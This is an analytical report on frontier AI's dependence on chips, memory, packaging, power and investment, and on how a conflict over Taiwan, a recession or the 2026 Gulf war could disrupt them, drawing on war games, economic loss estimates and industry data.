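# Frontier AI strategy through a large-scale conflict and a global recession

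## What does frontier AI depend on that a war or a recession could cut off?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building and running them. A handful of companies do that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. They need many thousands of specialized processors, called AI accelerators, to train each model, and more to answer users' requests. This computing power is usually called compute. Frontier AI therefore depends on a steady supply of advanced chips, very large sums of money, and a fairly small pool of people who can design the chips, run the factories and train the models. A war in East Asia could cut off the chips, a global downturn could cut off the money, and either could scatter the people. A war over Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, would probably also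 cause a downturn.

### From design to data center

Nvidia, in California, designs the circuits for its B300 accelerator but owns no chip factory. It sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the foundry for nearly all frontier AI chips, including the B300. It prints the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the excess.

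Lithography, the projecting step, determines how small the transistors can get. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that use it. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, including the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT for optics, so there are further bottlenecks in its own supply chain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI, estimates that TSMC uses ASML's machines to do about 90% of the world's leading-edge manufacturing (volume production with the most advanced processes). The *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report gives the time from bare wafer to finished chip as up to six months, with hundreds of steps.

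Ordinary memory cannot feed data to such a processor fast enough, so the B300 uses 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, mostly from South Korea. TSMC then places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, an advanced packaging method it calls CoWoS. The processor is unusable without its memory attached, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space.

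Contract manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers, which go into a data center. A large data center now draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Epoch AI models the cost of owning and running such a site in the United States at about $8.5 billion a year, most of it for servers and networking. On the same assumptions (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71% of capacity, and 14% overhead for cooling and other uses), electricity costs about $590 million a year, or about 7% of the total, but the site can't run without it.

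Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists most of the firms in the table below and describes the company's supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), covers the supply-chain tiers above and around Nvidia.

| Step | Main firms | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (US) | AMD, Google and Amazon (US); Huawei (China), mainly for Chinese buyers |
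| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | No equal elsewhere |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Nobody |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura and AMEC (China), in part |
| Leading-edge foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) | Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (US), at far smaller volume |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), about 85%; Micron (US), about 15% | CXMT (China), unproven |
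| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Samsung and Intel, with rival methods and smaller volume |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai and Wistron (Taiwan), Fabrinet (Thailand) | Several contract manufacturers |
| Data centers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle (US) | Many owners, wherever there is power |

Buyers have fewer alternatives than the list of names in the right-hand column suggests. AMD, Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia, but TSMC makes their chips too, so a buyer who switches between them still depends on Taiwan. Memory has three makers, and all three had effectively sold out when Epoch AI looked in May 2026, so a buyer who lost one supplier could not easily turn to another. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

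According to Epoch AI, the four big American chip designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge processors. Phones and computers used most of the other processors. If a crisis cut the world's foundry capacity by a third, AI companies could probably outbid phone makers for what remained. They could not do the same for packaging or memory, because those have few other buyers.

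China's own supply chain has different gaps. US export controls bar Chinese designers from having their best AI chips made at foreign foundries, so Huawei relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC and an older process. Goujon and colleagues report that TSMC has more than eleven times as much capacity at more advanced processes as Huawei and SMIC have at theirs. China has also yet to prove that it can mass-produce the memory these chips need. Its strength is electricity. Goujon and colleagues project that it will have enough for 280 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, more than double the US figure, though Huawei's current flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work. China is also the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, including germanium, which is used in the optical fiber that links servers. A breakdown in trade would therefore hurt both sides, and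 countries that make neither the chips nor the minerals would have little to bargain with.

### Chips already running and chips on order

The stock of compute is the AI chips already installed, and the flow is the new chips that arrive each year. Analysts measure both in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

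Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents running and receives 10,000 more each month. If a blockade stops all deliveries, a year later the developer will still have nearly 100,000, after a few have failed, instead of the 220,000 it had planned on. If deliveries continue but a power failure closes the buildings that hold half of its chips, it drops to 50,000 at once, and the new chips sit unused. Users would notice the power failure within minutes, but the effects of the blockade might not show for months, and then mainly as a next model that is late or smaller than planned.

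The example leaves out chips already in production. TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, so some chips would still arrive after the wafer lines stopped if packaging continued. However, a single event could halt both steps because both take place in Taiwan.

A foundry that could buy no new lithography machines would stop expanding but could keep making chips, since about 95% of the machines that ASML has sold in 30 years are still in use. It would still need spare parts and visiting engineers. Goujon and colleagues warn that China's imported tools would degrade and eventually fail if foreign suppliers stopped servicing them, as a bill before the US Congress would require.

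### Who pays, and with whose money

OpenAI is an extreme case of reliance on outside investors and lenders to cover a cash shortfall. It was on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Anthropic's losses are far smaller. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*, cites Financial Times figures of $567 million for Anthropic's quarterly operating loss and $13.5 billion for OpenAI's.

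The hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that own most AI data centers, used to be the financially safe part of the industry because search, advertising, software and online shopping paid for their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Those businesses no longer fully cover it. *The Figure That Explains What So Frightens Wall Street* (Padova, 2026), in the Israeli daily Globes, reports that five technology giants had invested $557 billion by the end of October 2026, more than their operations brought in. Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in the quarter to September, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon now fill the gap with bonds, new shares and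 off-balance-sheet deals, including a 100-year note sold by Alphabet.

Unlike OpenAI, these hyperscalers could still cut their spending to what they earn. That seems to matter more for survival than for growth, because a hyperscaler that lives within its income in a bad year still orders fewer chips. Smaller data center companies have less financial flexibility, and Nvidia warns investors that they may struggle to finance large projects at all.

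The suppliers are in better financial shape because they fund themselves from profits. ASML earned a gross margin of 52.8% in 2025 and returned €8.5 billion to shareholders, and Nvidia and TSMC are also profitable enough to fund themselves. But those profits come from other companies' capital expenditure, so they would shrink if the customers' funding did. In China the state provides more of the money, including a $47.5 billion national fund for the chip industry.

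### The specialists

Nvidia had about 42,000 employees at the start of 2026, of whom 31,000 worked in research and development. ASML has a little over 44,000. These workforces are small relative to the spending that depends on them, and only some of the employees could do any given job. Foundry engineers know how to keep a particular process running on particular machines, which a newcomer cannot learn from a manual, and a war could keep them from their plants or lead to their conscription. AI researchers can work in any country that lets them in, but they go where the chips are, so a long chip shortage could also cause a shortage of researchers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States in talent stems from its gap in compute. Goujon and colleagues explain that a lab with few chips runs fewer experiments, so it trains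 fewer researchers of its own and attracts fewer from elsewhere.

### Kinds of war and kinds of recession

The phrase "a war over Taiwan" covers a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion, which would affect the chip supply very differently. In a quarantine, China would control shipping to the island and present this as law enforcement, with coast guard crews stopping and inspecting vessels and turning some away. TSMC could keep working, and finished chips, which usually travel by air, could keep leaving for as long as airlines and insurers were willing. A blockade is an act of war that would close Taiwan's sea and air traffic by military force. Chips would pile up on the island while it ran down its stocks of chemicals and fuel, nearly all of the fuel being imported. Production could restart fairly soon after a short blockade. An invasion would add ground fighting that damaged factories and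 power lines and harmed the people who run them, and it might leave little production to restart.

A global recession is a year in which world output per person falls and many countries' economies shrink at once. The last two were in 2009 and 2020. The effect on AI depends on where the recession starts. If it starts elsewhere, such as with an oil shock or a banking crisis, advertisers and cloud customers spend less and lenders grow cautious, but the case for investing in AI may survive and the chip factories are intact. A rich company could even buy at lower prices. If it starts with AI, because investors decide that the data centers will not earn back their cost, the firms that most need money lose it first. Chip orders and construction then fall, and the losses spread to the pension funds, insurers and banks that Moltzen lists as holders of the debt. Lower interest rates would help in the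 first case but might help much less in the second, because investors would doubt whether anyone will pay for the product.

As of December 2026, there is no war over Taiwan and no global recession. But the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) recounts how a long war in the Gulf, which began with the US-Israeli attack on Iran on February 28, forced Qatar to halt production of helium, which chip factories need. Qatar had been the source of about a third of the world's supply. The world economy has still kept growing, and AI spending has grown much faster. Market analysts at TrendForce expect nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to raise capital expenditure by 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. However, The Information has also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling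 rental rates, which raise some doubts about demand.

### Why so much sits in so few places

The chip supply became fragile unintentionally, as production concentrated where it worked best. Taiwan has more than 300 chip companies close together, covering every stage from design to final testing, and the Stimson Center credits this closeness for much of their skill. That skill raises yield, the number of usable chips from each wafer. If a wafer costs $20,000 to process and has room for 60 chips, an experienced factory that gets 48 good ones pays about $417 for each, while a new factory that gets 30 pays about $667 and has fewer to sell. Yield improves with repetition, so each order that goes to the experienced factory widens its lead, and a customer who splits an order between the two pays more while the new factory learns.

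Concentrated chip production trades resilience, the ability of a supply chain to keep delivering or recover quickly after a shock, for efficiency. Concentration makes chips cheaper and better in every year without a crisis, but it also creates single points of failure, where one earthquake, blockade or export ban can stop everyone at once. A spare factory costs money every year and may never be needed, and a company that pays for one has to compete with rivals that did not. Nvidia's buyers have had good commercial reasons to prefer the cheaper chip, and a private firm bears only part of the loss if the supply fails, so governments often have to decide whether to pay for protection.

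## How much chip supply would a conflict over Taiwan remove, and for how long?

The value of protection depends on how much supply a conflict would remove, and published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chips differ widely. In a February 2026 study of five possible futures for the Taiwan Strait, Bloomberg Economics put the island's share of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 62%, based on factory capacity in 2024. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, published in the New York Times the same month, gave 90% for high-end chips. The figures probably differ because the sources define advanced chips differently. Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out*, applies a figure of more than 90% mainly to chips made with TSMC's 3-nanometer process, one of its newest, while Bloomberg's figure seems to include older processes in which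 Samsung and Intel have more capacity.

The difference matters for AI because the big AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's leading-edge processors in 2025. If a conflict removed 62% of the supply, the remaining 38% would be about three times what AI used. If it removed 90%, the 10% left would not be enough for AI even if phone makers got none. Either way, AI companies could not switch foundries immediately, because engineers have to rework a chip designed for TSMC's process before another foundry can make it.

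The dependence on Taiwan for advanced packaging is, if anything, greater, although nobody seems to publish an equally clear percentage for it. Mickle reports that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Phoenix in October 2025 to celebrate the company's first American-made AI chip, the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Losing access to Taiwan would therefore stop production of nearly all new frontier accelerators at first, including those whose processors were made elsewhere.

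### Quarantine

China could start a quarantine by announcing that ships bound for Taiwan must stop at a Chinese port for inspection. Its coast guard might not have to board many of them, because the shipping experts Cancian and his colleagues interviewed all expected commercial lines to obey.

Insurance would also discourage shipping. War-risk premiums tend to be several times actual losses, so on a route that loses 1% of its ships, an owner might pay 3% to 4% of the ship's value for cover. In practice, commercial insurance breaks down once losses reach a high single-digit percentage of ships. Almost all charters also contain a clause that ends cover in the affected area if any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include China and the United States, start fighting each other.

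A quarantine could therefore cut off Taiwan's fuel almost as thoroughly as a blockade, but chip supply would be less exposed. The raw materials for chips are neither heavy nor bulky. Cancian concludes that production could continue if the factories had priority for electricity and water, and if aircraft could still carry finished chips out and bring in hazardous chemicals and gases, which civilian planes would need waivers to carry. Most staff could still get to work. For the first few weeks, then, AI developers might see little effect beyond higher freight costs.

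How much chip supply would be lost depends a lot on the airports. Bloomberg Economics expects China would probably patrol the air as well, and make planes declare their cargo or land in China for inspection. If airlines complied, China could decide shipment by shipment which chips left the island.

### Blockade, and the CSIS war games

The most detailed public work on a blockade is a set of 26 war games that Cancian and his colleagues ran for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and published in July 2025. They set the games in 2028 and gave each side four levels of escalation. China's levels were coast guard boardings, submarines and mines, open attacks at sea, and strikes on Taiwan, American forces and possibly Japan. On the other side, Taiwan kept its forces close to home at the lowest level, and the United States struck the Chinese mainland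 at the highest.

In 21 of the games, the staff fixed a level for each side and played 20 weeks in weekly steps. In the other five, outside experts, including retired generals and admirals, chose their own level and played three to five weeks of the game in a day. For each week, a set of models calculated which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity and economy.

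The team first calculated what would happen if nothing got through. Taiwan held about 12 days of natural gas, 45 days of coal and 146 days of oil. In week 3, with no gas left, electricity production falls to 73% of normal. Chip factories keep running because the team gave them priority, but other manufacturing drops by half. In week 9 the coal runs out, electricity falls to 24% of normal, and nearly all manufacturing stops, including chips. When the oil runs out in week 21, electricity falls to 17%, all of it from nuclear and renewable power.

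Preparation would delay the collapse in chip production somewhat. With two extra weeks of fuel and a rationing plan, production would still be at half its usual level in week 12 and would collapse around week 18. Taiwan's own energy plans would hasten the collapse to week 7, because they replace nuclear power and some coal with gas, which is hard to store.

Press accounts such as Defense News reported the result as electricity falling to 20% of normal. The full report gives that figure when discussing an American airlift, which could deliver enough food but not enough fuel. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) also uses 20% as a round number for week 9. The exact figure matters less than whether there is enough power to make chips. Under the team's rules, electronics makers get only 8% of their usual power when electricity is at 20% of normal. At 40%, they get more than half and can still make some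 chips.

The games' outcomes varied widely. In one, China attacked ships at sea while the United States escorted convoys. Electricity fell to a low of 35% but recovered fully within the 20 weeks, and more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. In another, China bombed the power grid and American bases, while the United States did not attack the Chinese mainland. Electricity supply met 24% of demand, and the United States and Taiwan lost 33 surface warships, including two aircraft carriers. Without American forces, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan.

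I would put most weight on the fuel timetable, which is mostly arithmetic, and it is already a little optimistic.

The game assumes that Taiwan's last nuclear plant is still running, but the plant closed in May 2025, removing about 6% of generating capacity. The outcome also depends on choices that a game cannot settle. Cancian declares no winners because nobody knows how much hardship Taiwan would accept or what losses China would tolerate. The team assumed that Taiwan resists, and left out nuclear weapons, sanctions and any counter-blockade of China. No players came from China. The results can't be used to estimate odds, since the team chose which scenarios to play. The team also used a rule to decide whether chip factories would keep power while households went without, but a real government would face that as a political choice.

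Chip factories that lost power during a blockade could stay shut for months after it ended. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, says that a chip factory that shuts down in a blackout cannot resume for 90 days. Suppose a blockade closes sea and air for 20 weeks and the factories lose power in week 9. If power returns when the blockade ends, Gelsinger's figure means they restart around week 33, having lost 24 weeks of output. Turning a processor into a finished accelerator usually takes 16 weeks, so the first accelerators built after the restart would arrive around week 49, though any finished chips stuck on the island could leave as soon as the blockade lifted. A blockade of under five months could therefore disrupt deliveries for most of a year.

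Buyers' inventories would cover only part of that gap. Bloomberg Economics expects them to run out within weeks, but Mickle describes a confidential 2022 industry report which estimated that many of the biggest American technology companies would have enough chips for several months.

### Taiwan's answer on energy

Gelsinger made his remark on a podcast in July 2026, and added that restricting Taiwan's power would hurt the world economy more than the Great Depression did. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs replied on July 19 that nearly all of the island's chip companies had kept operating after the major earthquakes of 1999 and 2024, and had met foreign demand through the pandemic, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry also said that Taiwan had diversified its oil and gas sources, and that the state power company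 had kept an operating reserve of more than 10% on 342 days in 2025.

This is decent evidence about earthquakes and peak demand on hot afternoons, but it has little bearing on a blockade, because an earthquake leaves the ports open. The operating reserve measures spare generating capacity, and a gas plant adds to it whether the tanks hold ten days of fuel or a hundred. To answer Gelsinger, the ministry needed to say how long the stocks would last without imports, and its reply did not. Eight days later, although domestic supply was stable, the government brought forward its winter oil and gas planning because the Middle East conflict had spread to the Red Sea (Chuang, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*, 2026).

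The ministry's case is stronger if the shortage is partial. Oxford Economics' *Silicon’s Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) calls Taiwan particularly vulnerable to a gas shortage, but expects the grid to protect chip factories at first while households and lower-value manufacturers bear the burden. If half the usual fuel got through, chip factories would probably be among the last to shut down.

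### Invasion

An invasion would probably include a blockade, so it would have the effects described above as well as causing physical destruction. Bloomberg Economics expects China to open with a massive wave of strikes. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industry, so even accurate missiles might damage chip factories. Cyberattacks and severed undersea cables could disable the factories' utilities, and engineers might be unwilling to work under siege. The risk is greater because most of the chip industry is around Hsinchu, next to the beaches that Mickle describes as the best place for an amphibious assault.

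Taiwan's power grid would be hard to keep running under bombing. In the CSIS games, each ton of bombs removes 8.2 megawatts of capacity, and Taiwan can repair 1,738 megawatts a week, so about 212 tons a week would cancel out the repairs. In a variant with a hardened grid that suffers half the damage and recovers twice as fast, the figure rises to about 850 tons. Hardening would make a large difference against a limited bombing campaign but would not save the grid from a sustained one.

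### What the loss estimates assume

The table compares four estimates of the output lost in these scenarios, including one from Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. All but the industry report cover the first year.

| Estimate | Scenario | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | US-China war | 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) | 6.6% | 11% | 40% |
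| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Full blockade | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Vision of Humanity | Blockade | 2.8% ($2.7 trillion) | – | 7% | Nearly 40% |
| Industry report, 2022, in Mickle | Taiwan's chips cut off | – | 11% | 16% | – |

The crucial assumption is how much of a product's value disappears when one chip is missing. Bloomberg Economics assumes that output falls in line with chip supply. In its blockade scenario, production of advanced electronics drops by 60%, and production of cars and home electronics by 30%. In its war scenario, the drops outside China are 75% and 65% respectively. US-China trade also stops, ports across East Asia lose capacity, and markets panic about as much as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If every industry that depends on chips came to a halt, the world's loss would exceed 15%.

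Bloomberg's economists think a war of a few months is plausible but count a full year for simplicity, which raises their war figure. Leaving out a Chinese ban on mineral exports lowers it. They also warn that a crash in AI shares could make the financial shock larger than their model implies.

The blockade estimates are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg's 5.3% is about $5.9 trillion, more than twice the institute's $2.7 trillion, yet its estimate of Taiwan's own loss is less than a third of the institute's. Bloomberg's 12.5% for Taiwan looks too low if nearly all manufacturing stops in week 9 of a year-long blockade. The institute's world total is closer to an older Rhodium Group estimate of $2 trillion, which Cancian summarizes and which Rhodium's researchers called a minimum.

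The 2022 industry report, which the consulting firm McKinsey wrote for the Semiconductor Industry Association, examined what would happen if companies couldn't get chips from the island. Its estimates of American and Chinese losses were higher than Bloomberg's for an actual war. Because the report is confidential, outsiders cannot check why. The safest reading of all four studies is that a blockade would cost trillions of dollars and a war several times the lowest blockade figure. Even a 2.8% loss would erase most of a normal year's growth, so AI companies would probably lose chips and funding at the same time.

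### Why recovery estimates run from 20 months to 15 years

Estimates of how long the world would need to recover from the loss of Taiwan's chip industry range from about 20 months to about 15 years, mostly because they measure different things. The shortest is the time other firms would need to catch up with TSMC's technology. The longest, from 2022, is the time needed to replace the island's whole output if the industry were destroyed along with its tools and engineers. Cancian says building comparable factories elsewhere could take a decade.

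Lead times explain much of the spread. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years. The equipment, largely from ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing it and reaching a good yield takes the rest. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, because permits and preparation add to about three years of construction.

Those figures are for single projects in ordinary times. After the loss of Taiwan, every chipmaker would want the same machines at once, and most would have to wait. Suppose toolmakers could equip enough factories to replace a tenth of Taiwan's lost capacity each year, beginning two years after the war. Half would be back 7 years after the war, and all of it after 12. With a shortage of experienced engineers as well, full replacement could plausibly take 15 years.

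AI might recover much sooner than the rest of the chip industry because it uses so few of the processors. At the same made-up rate, new factories would match AI's 2025 consumption within about four years of the war, provided AI companies outbid everyone else and governments let them. Packaging and memory would also have to recover as quickly. Packaging could easily determine when AI recovers, because AI companies have few other buyers to outbid for it. A later section covers how far factories outside Taiwan have already shortened the wait.

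The 15-year figure applies only if an invasion wrecks the industry. After a quarantine or blockade in which the factories survive, the delay would more likely be weeks or months.

### Would the United States or China lose more compute?

American developers would lose more new chips than Chinese developers, because their chips come from TSMC while Huawei's come from SMIC on the mainland, where a war over Taiwan might not stop production. Bloomberg Economics finds a similar pattern across the whole economy, with a 30% chip shortfall in China and cuts of 65% to 75% in chip-using output elsewhere. South Korea's economy would shrink by 23% in the same scenario, which could disrupt the supply of its high-bandwidth memory. China would also lose foreign memory and any foreign accelerators it still buys or smuggles.

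But American developers have far more chips installed, and those would keep running. To take invented numbers, suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 15. After a war, the United States adds 5 a year from factories outside Taiwan and China adds 10. China closes the gap of 85 units by 5 a year, so it needs 17 years to catch up. If China can raise its output to 30 a year, it needs less than three and a half years. The balance therefore depends less on the initial loss than on which side can expand production faster afterward, which is hard to forecast, particularly if each side attacks the other's factories.

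China would gain little by capturing TSMC's plants. Vision of Humanity argues that even if China seized them intact, it would struggle to run them under sanctions and without much of the staff. China might gain more from a quarantine. Cancian assumes that its coast guard would board other ships but let trade between China and Taiwan continue. Chinese manufacturers could then keep buying Taiwanese chips, but export controls would still block sales of the best AI chips unless the United States lifted those controls as part of a settlement.

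### How likely is a conflict?

Around the start of 2026, users of Manifold, a prediction site where people bet with play money, put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Both figures imply a chance of roughly 11% a year. They are somewhat dated, since part of the period they cover has passed without an invasion. They also seem to leave out quarantines and blockades, so the chance of a serious disruption to chip supply should be higher. But most of the bettors are not China specialists, and they have no series of similar cases to learn from.

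Professional analysts tend to avoid giving precise probabilities for a conflict. Bloomberg Economics gives both a war and a total blockade a low probability for now, but says the risk of conflict is rising. It considers a further rise in tension the most likely of its five scenarios for the next five years, and estimates that this would cost about 0.2% of world output. Cancian takes no position on how likely a conflict is.

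Many people focus on 2027 because Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the region, told the Senate in March 2021 that the threat to Taiwan could materialize within six years. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at the CSIS launch that this had drawn too much attention to one year. He said Xi Jinping wanted the armed forces to be ready by 2027, which doesn't mean he plans to use them then.

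## What did the 2026 war in the Gulf do to the AI supply chain?

The war that began on February 28, 2026 subjected the AI supply chain to a real shortage. Iran responded to the US-Israeli attack by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The blockage cut off Qatar's helium and about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is chilled so that ships can carry it. Six weeks later, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) forecast the effects on AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It concluded that the war probably would not be a major problem for the industry unless it escalated dramatically. The table gives its ratings.

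| Part of the supply chain | How the war could affect it | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
| Data centers in the US | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centers in Europe and the rest of Asia | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centers in the Gulf | Attacks, political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas income, caution | High | Medium to high |

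The strait stayed shut long enough to make this a fair test. Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June during a ceasefire but declared the strait closed again within days (MarineLink, *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps*, 2026). In August, ship trackers saw no Qatari gas tankers pass through (MarineLink, *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits*, 2026), though some may have switched off their transponders. Traffic picked up in September. In early November, Iran was still offering to reopen the strait if the United States met its conditions (Euronews, *Iran says it can reopen Hormuz in two days*, 2026).

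### TSMC's power bill

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and by April gas prices in Asia and Europe had risen by about 70%. Epoch AI still rated the risk to chip factories as low, mainly because electricity is a small part of a chip's cost.

TSMC used about 25 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price of about 11 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost a little under $3 billion, which Epoch AI puts at less than 3% of the company's revenue.

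TSMC spends about $3 of every $100 in sales on electricity and keeps more than $50 as operating profit. If power prices doubled and TSMC could pass none of the increase on, its profit would fall from $50 to $47. If prices rose tenfold, the power bill would be $30 and the profit $23. The profit would disappear only if prices reached nearly 18 times their old level. Epoch AI puts the threshold for a threat to production at well over ten times.

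Actual price rises were far smaller than that. Even if power prices had risen as much as gas prices had by April, TSMC would have paid about $2 more per $100 of sales. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure could almost quadruple European gas prices. A similar rise in Taiwan's power prices would cost TSMC about $9 per $100 of sales.

TSMC could also pass the higher electricity cost on to Nvidia. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells an accelerator for $40,000, pays its suppliers $10,000 and keeps $30,000 as gross profit. If electricity makes up 3% of the suppliers' share, it accounts for about $300 per accelerator. A tenfold rise in electricity prices would add $2,700, which Nvidia could cover from its gross profit without raising its own price.

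For a similar reason, data centers that are already running would stay on even if power became much more expensive. Power for one H100 costs about $1,000 a year, while the chip rents for more than $15,000. Planned data centers are more vulnerable, because smaller cloud companies have thinner margins and a 10% to 20% increase in total costs could end some projects. Epoch AI expected the United States to eventually absorb some of the data centers that Europe and Asia lost. American gas prices had stayed stable because the country's export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not bid for more of its gas.

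### Where the argument from margins breaks down

In a shortage, prices rise until some buyers drop out, usually those who earn the least from each unit they buy. A chipmaker earns so much from each kilowatt-hour of electricity that it should be among the last to drop out.

This holds only if somebody has fuel to sell and governments let the highest bidder buy it. If no tankers can reach Taiwan, its gas will run out whatever TSMC offers to pay. If the government rations electricity, it can put homes and hospitals ahead of factories, and Taiwan already subsidizes household power relative to industrial power. Epoch AI suspected that chip factories would be the last industrial customers to lose power. That seems likely given how much of Taiwan's economy depends on them, but it is a judgment about politics, and TSMC's margins are weak evidence for it.

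Foreign governments can also block exports. On July 10, China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own supply, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026). Buyers abroad could not get around the ban by paying more.

Taiwan got through the spring and summer without running short of gas. Its government said early in the war that an unnamed "major" LNG producer had promised to meet its needs. *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock*, published by the investment site Invezz in the first weeks of the war, also reports that Taiwan was restarting idle coal plants. Domestic supply was still stable in late July, and since Taiwan stores less than two weeks' worth of gas, tankers from other countries must have kept arriving. The war therefore tested Taiwan's ability to find new sellers rather than how long its stocks would last.

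### Helium

Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and they have no affordable substitute. Penn State physicist Moses Chan said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon might cost 10,000 times as much.

Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other users for helium. It cited an estimate that they consume 24% of the world's helium, while the Gulf supplies about a third. If the Gulf's share were lost and chipmakers still bought their usual amount, the supply left for everyone else would fall from 76% of normal world output to 43%, a cut of more than 40%. That would hurt hospitals and laboratories, but it need not stop any chip factories.

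Taiwan was more exposed than any other major buyer. It got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By mid-July, though, customs data showed that the United States had become the leading helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The new supply cost more, and a large Japanese gas company raised its domestic helium prices by over 30% from July (Chiang, 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). The switch also left Asian chipmakers dependent on one country again, a risk that Wang (2026) raised in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*.

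In November, about 30% of the world's helium was still cut off. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. SK Hynix had said early in the war that the shortage would almost certainly not affect it.

Production figures would be better evidence than one chemist's impression, because a plant can slow down without closing. Chip prices would not show whether production slowed, because the memory makers had sold out on AI demand and their prices would have been high without a war. But a long stoppage at TSMC or SK Hynix would have been very hard to hide from customers who were waiting for every chip, so Epoch AI's low rating for the chip factories looks right so far.

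The US government seems more concerned about the next helium shortage. It sold its federal helium reserve in 2024 and added helium to its list of critical materials in October 2026, as St. John (2026) reported in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

### The strikes on data centers

On March 1, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed close enough to an AWS site in Bahrain to damage it. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) describes these as the first known deliberate wartime attacks on commercial data centers. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said that Amazon supported the American military.

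AWS's service log shows how its backup system failed. AWS divides each region into availability zones of one or more data centers, and the UAE region has three zones. Its main storage service can survive the loss of an entire zone. On Sunday afternoon, the first zone caught fire and the fire department cut the power. Storage kept working, and customers who ran copies of their software in several zones stayed online. When a second zone lost power the next morning, storage requests began to fail at high rates, and customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region.

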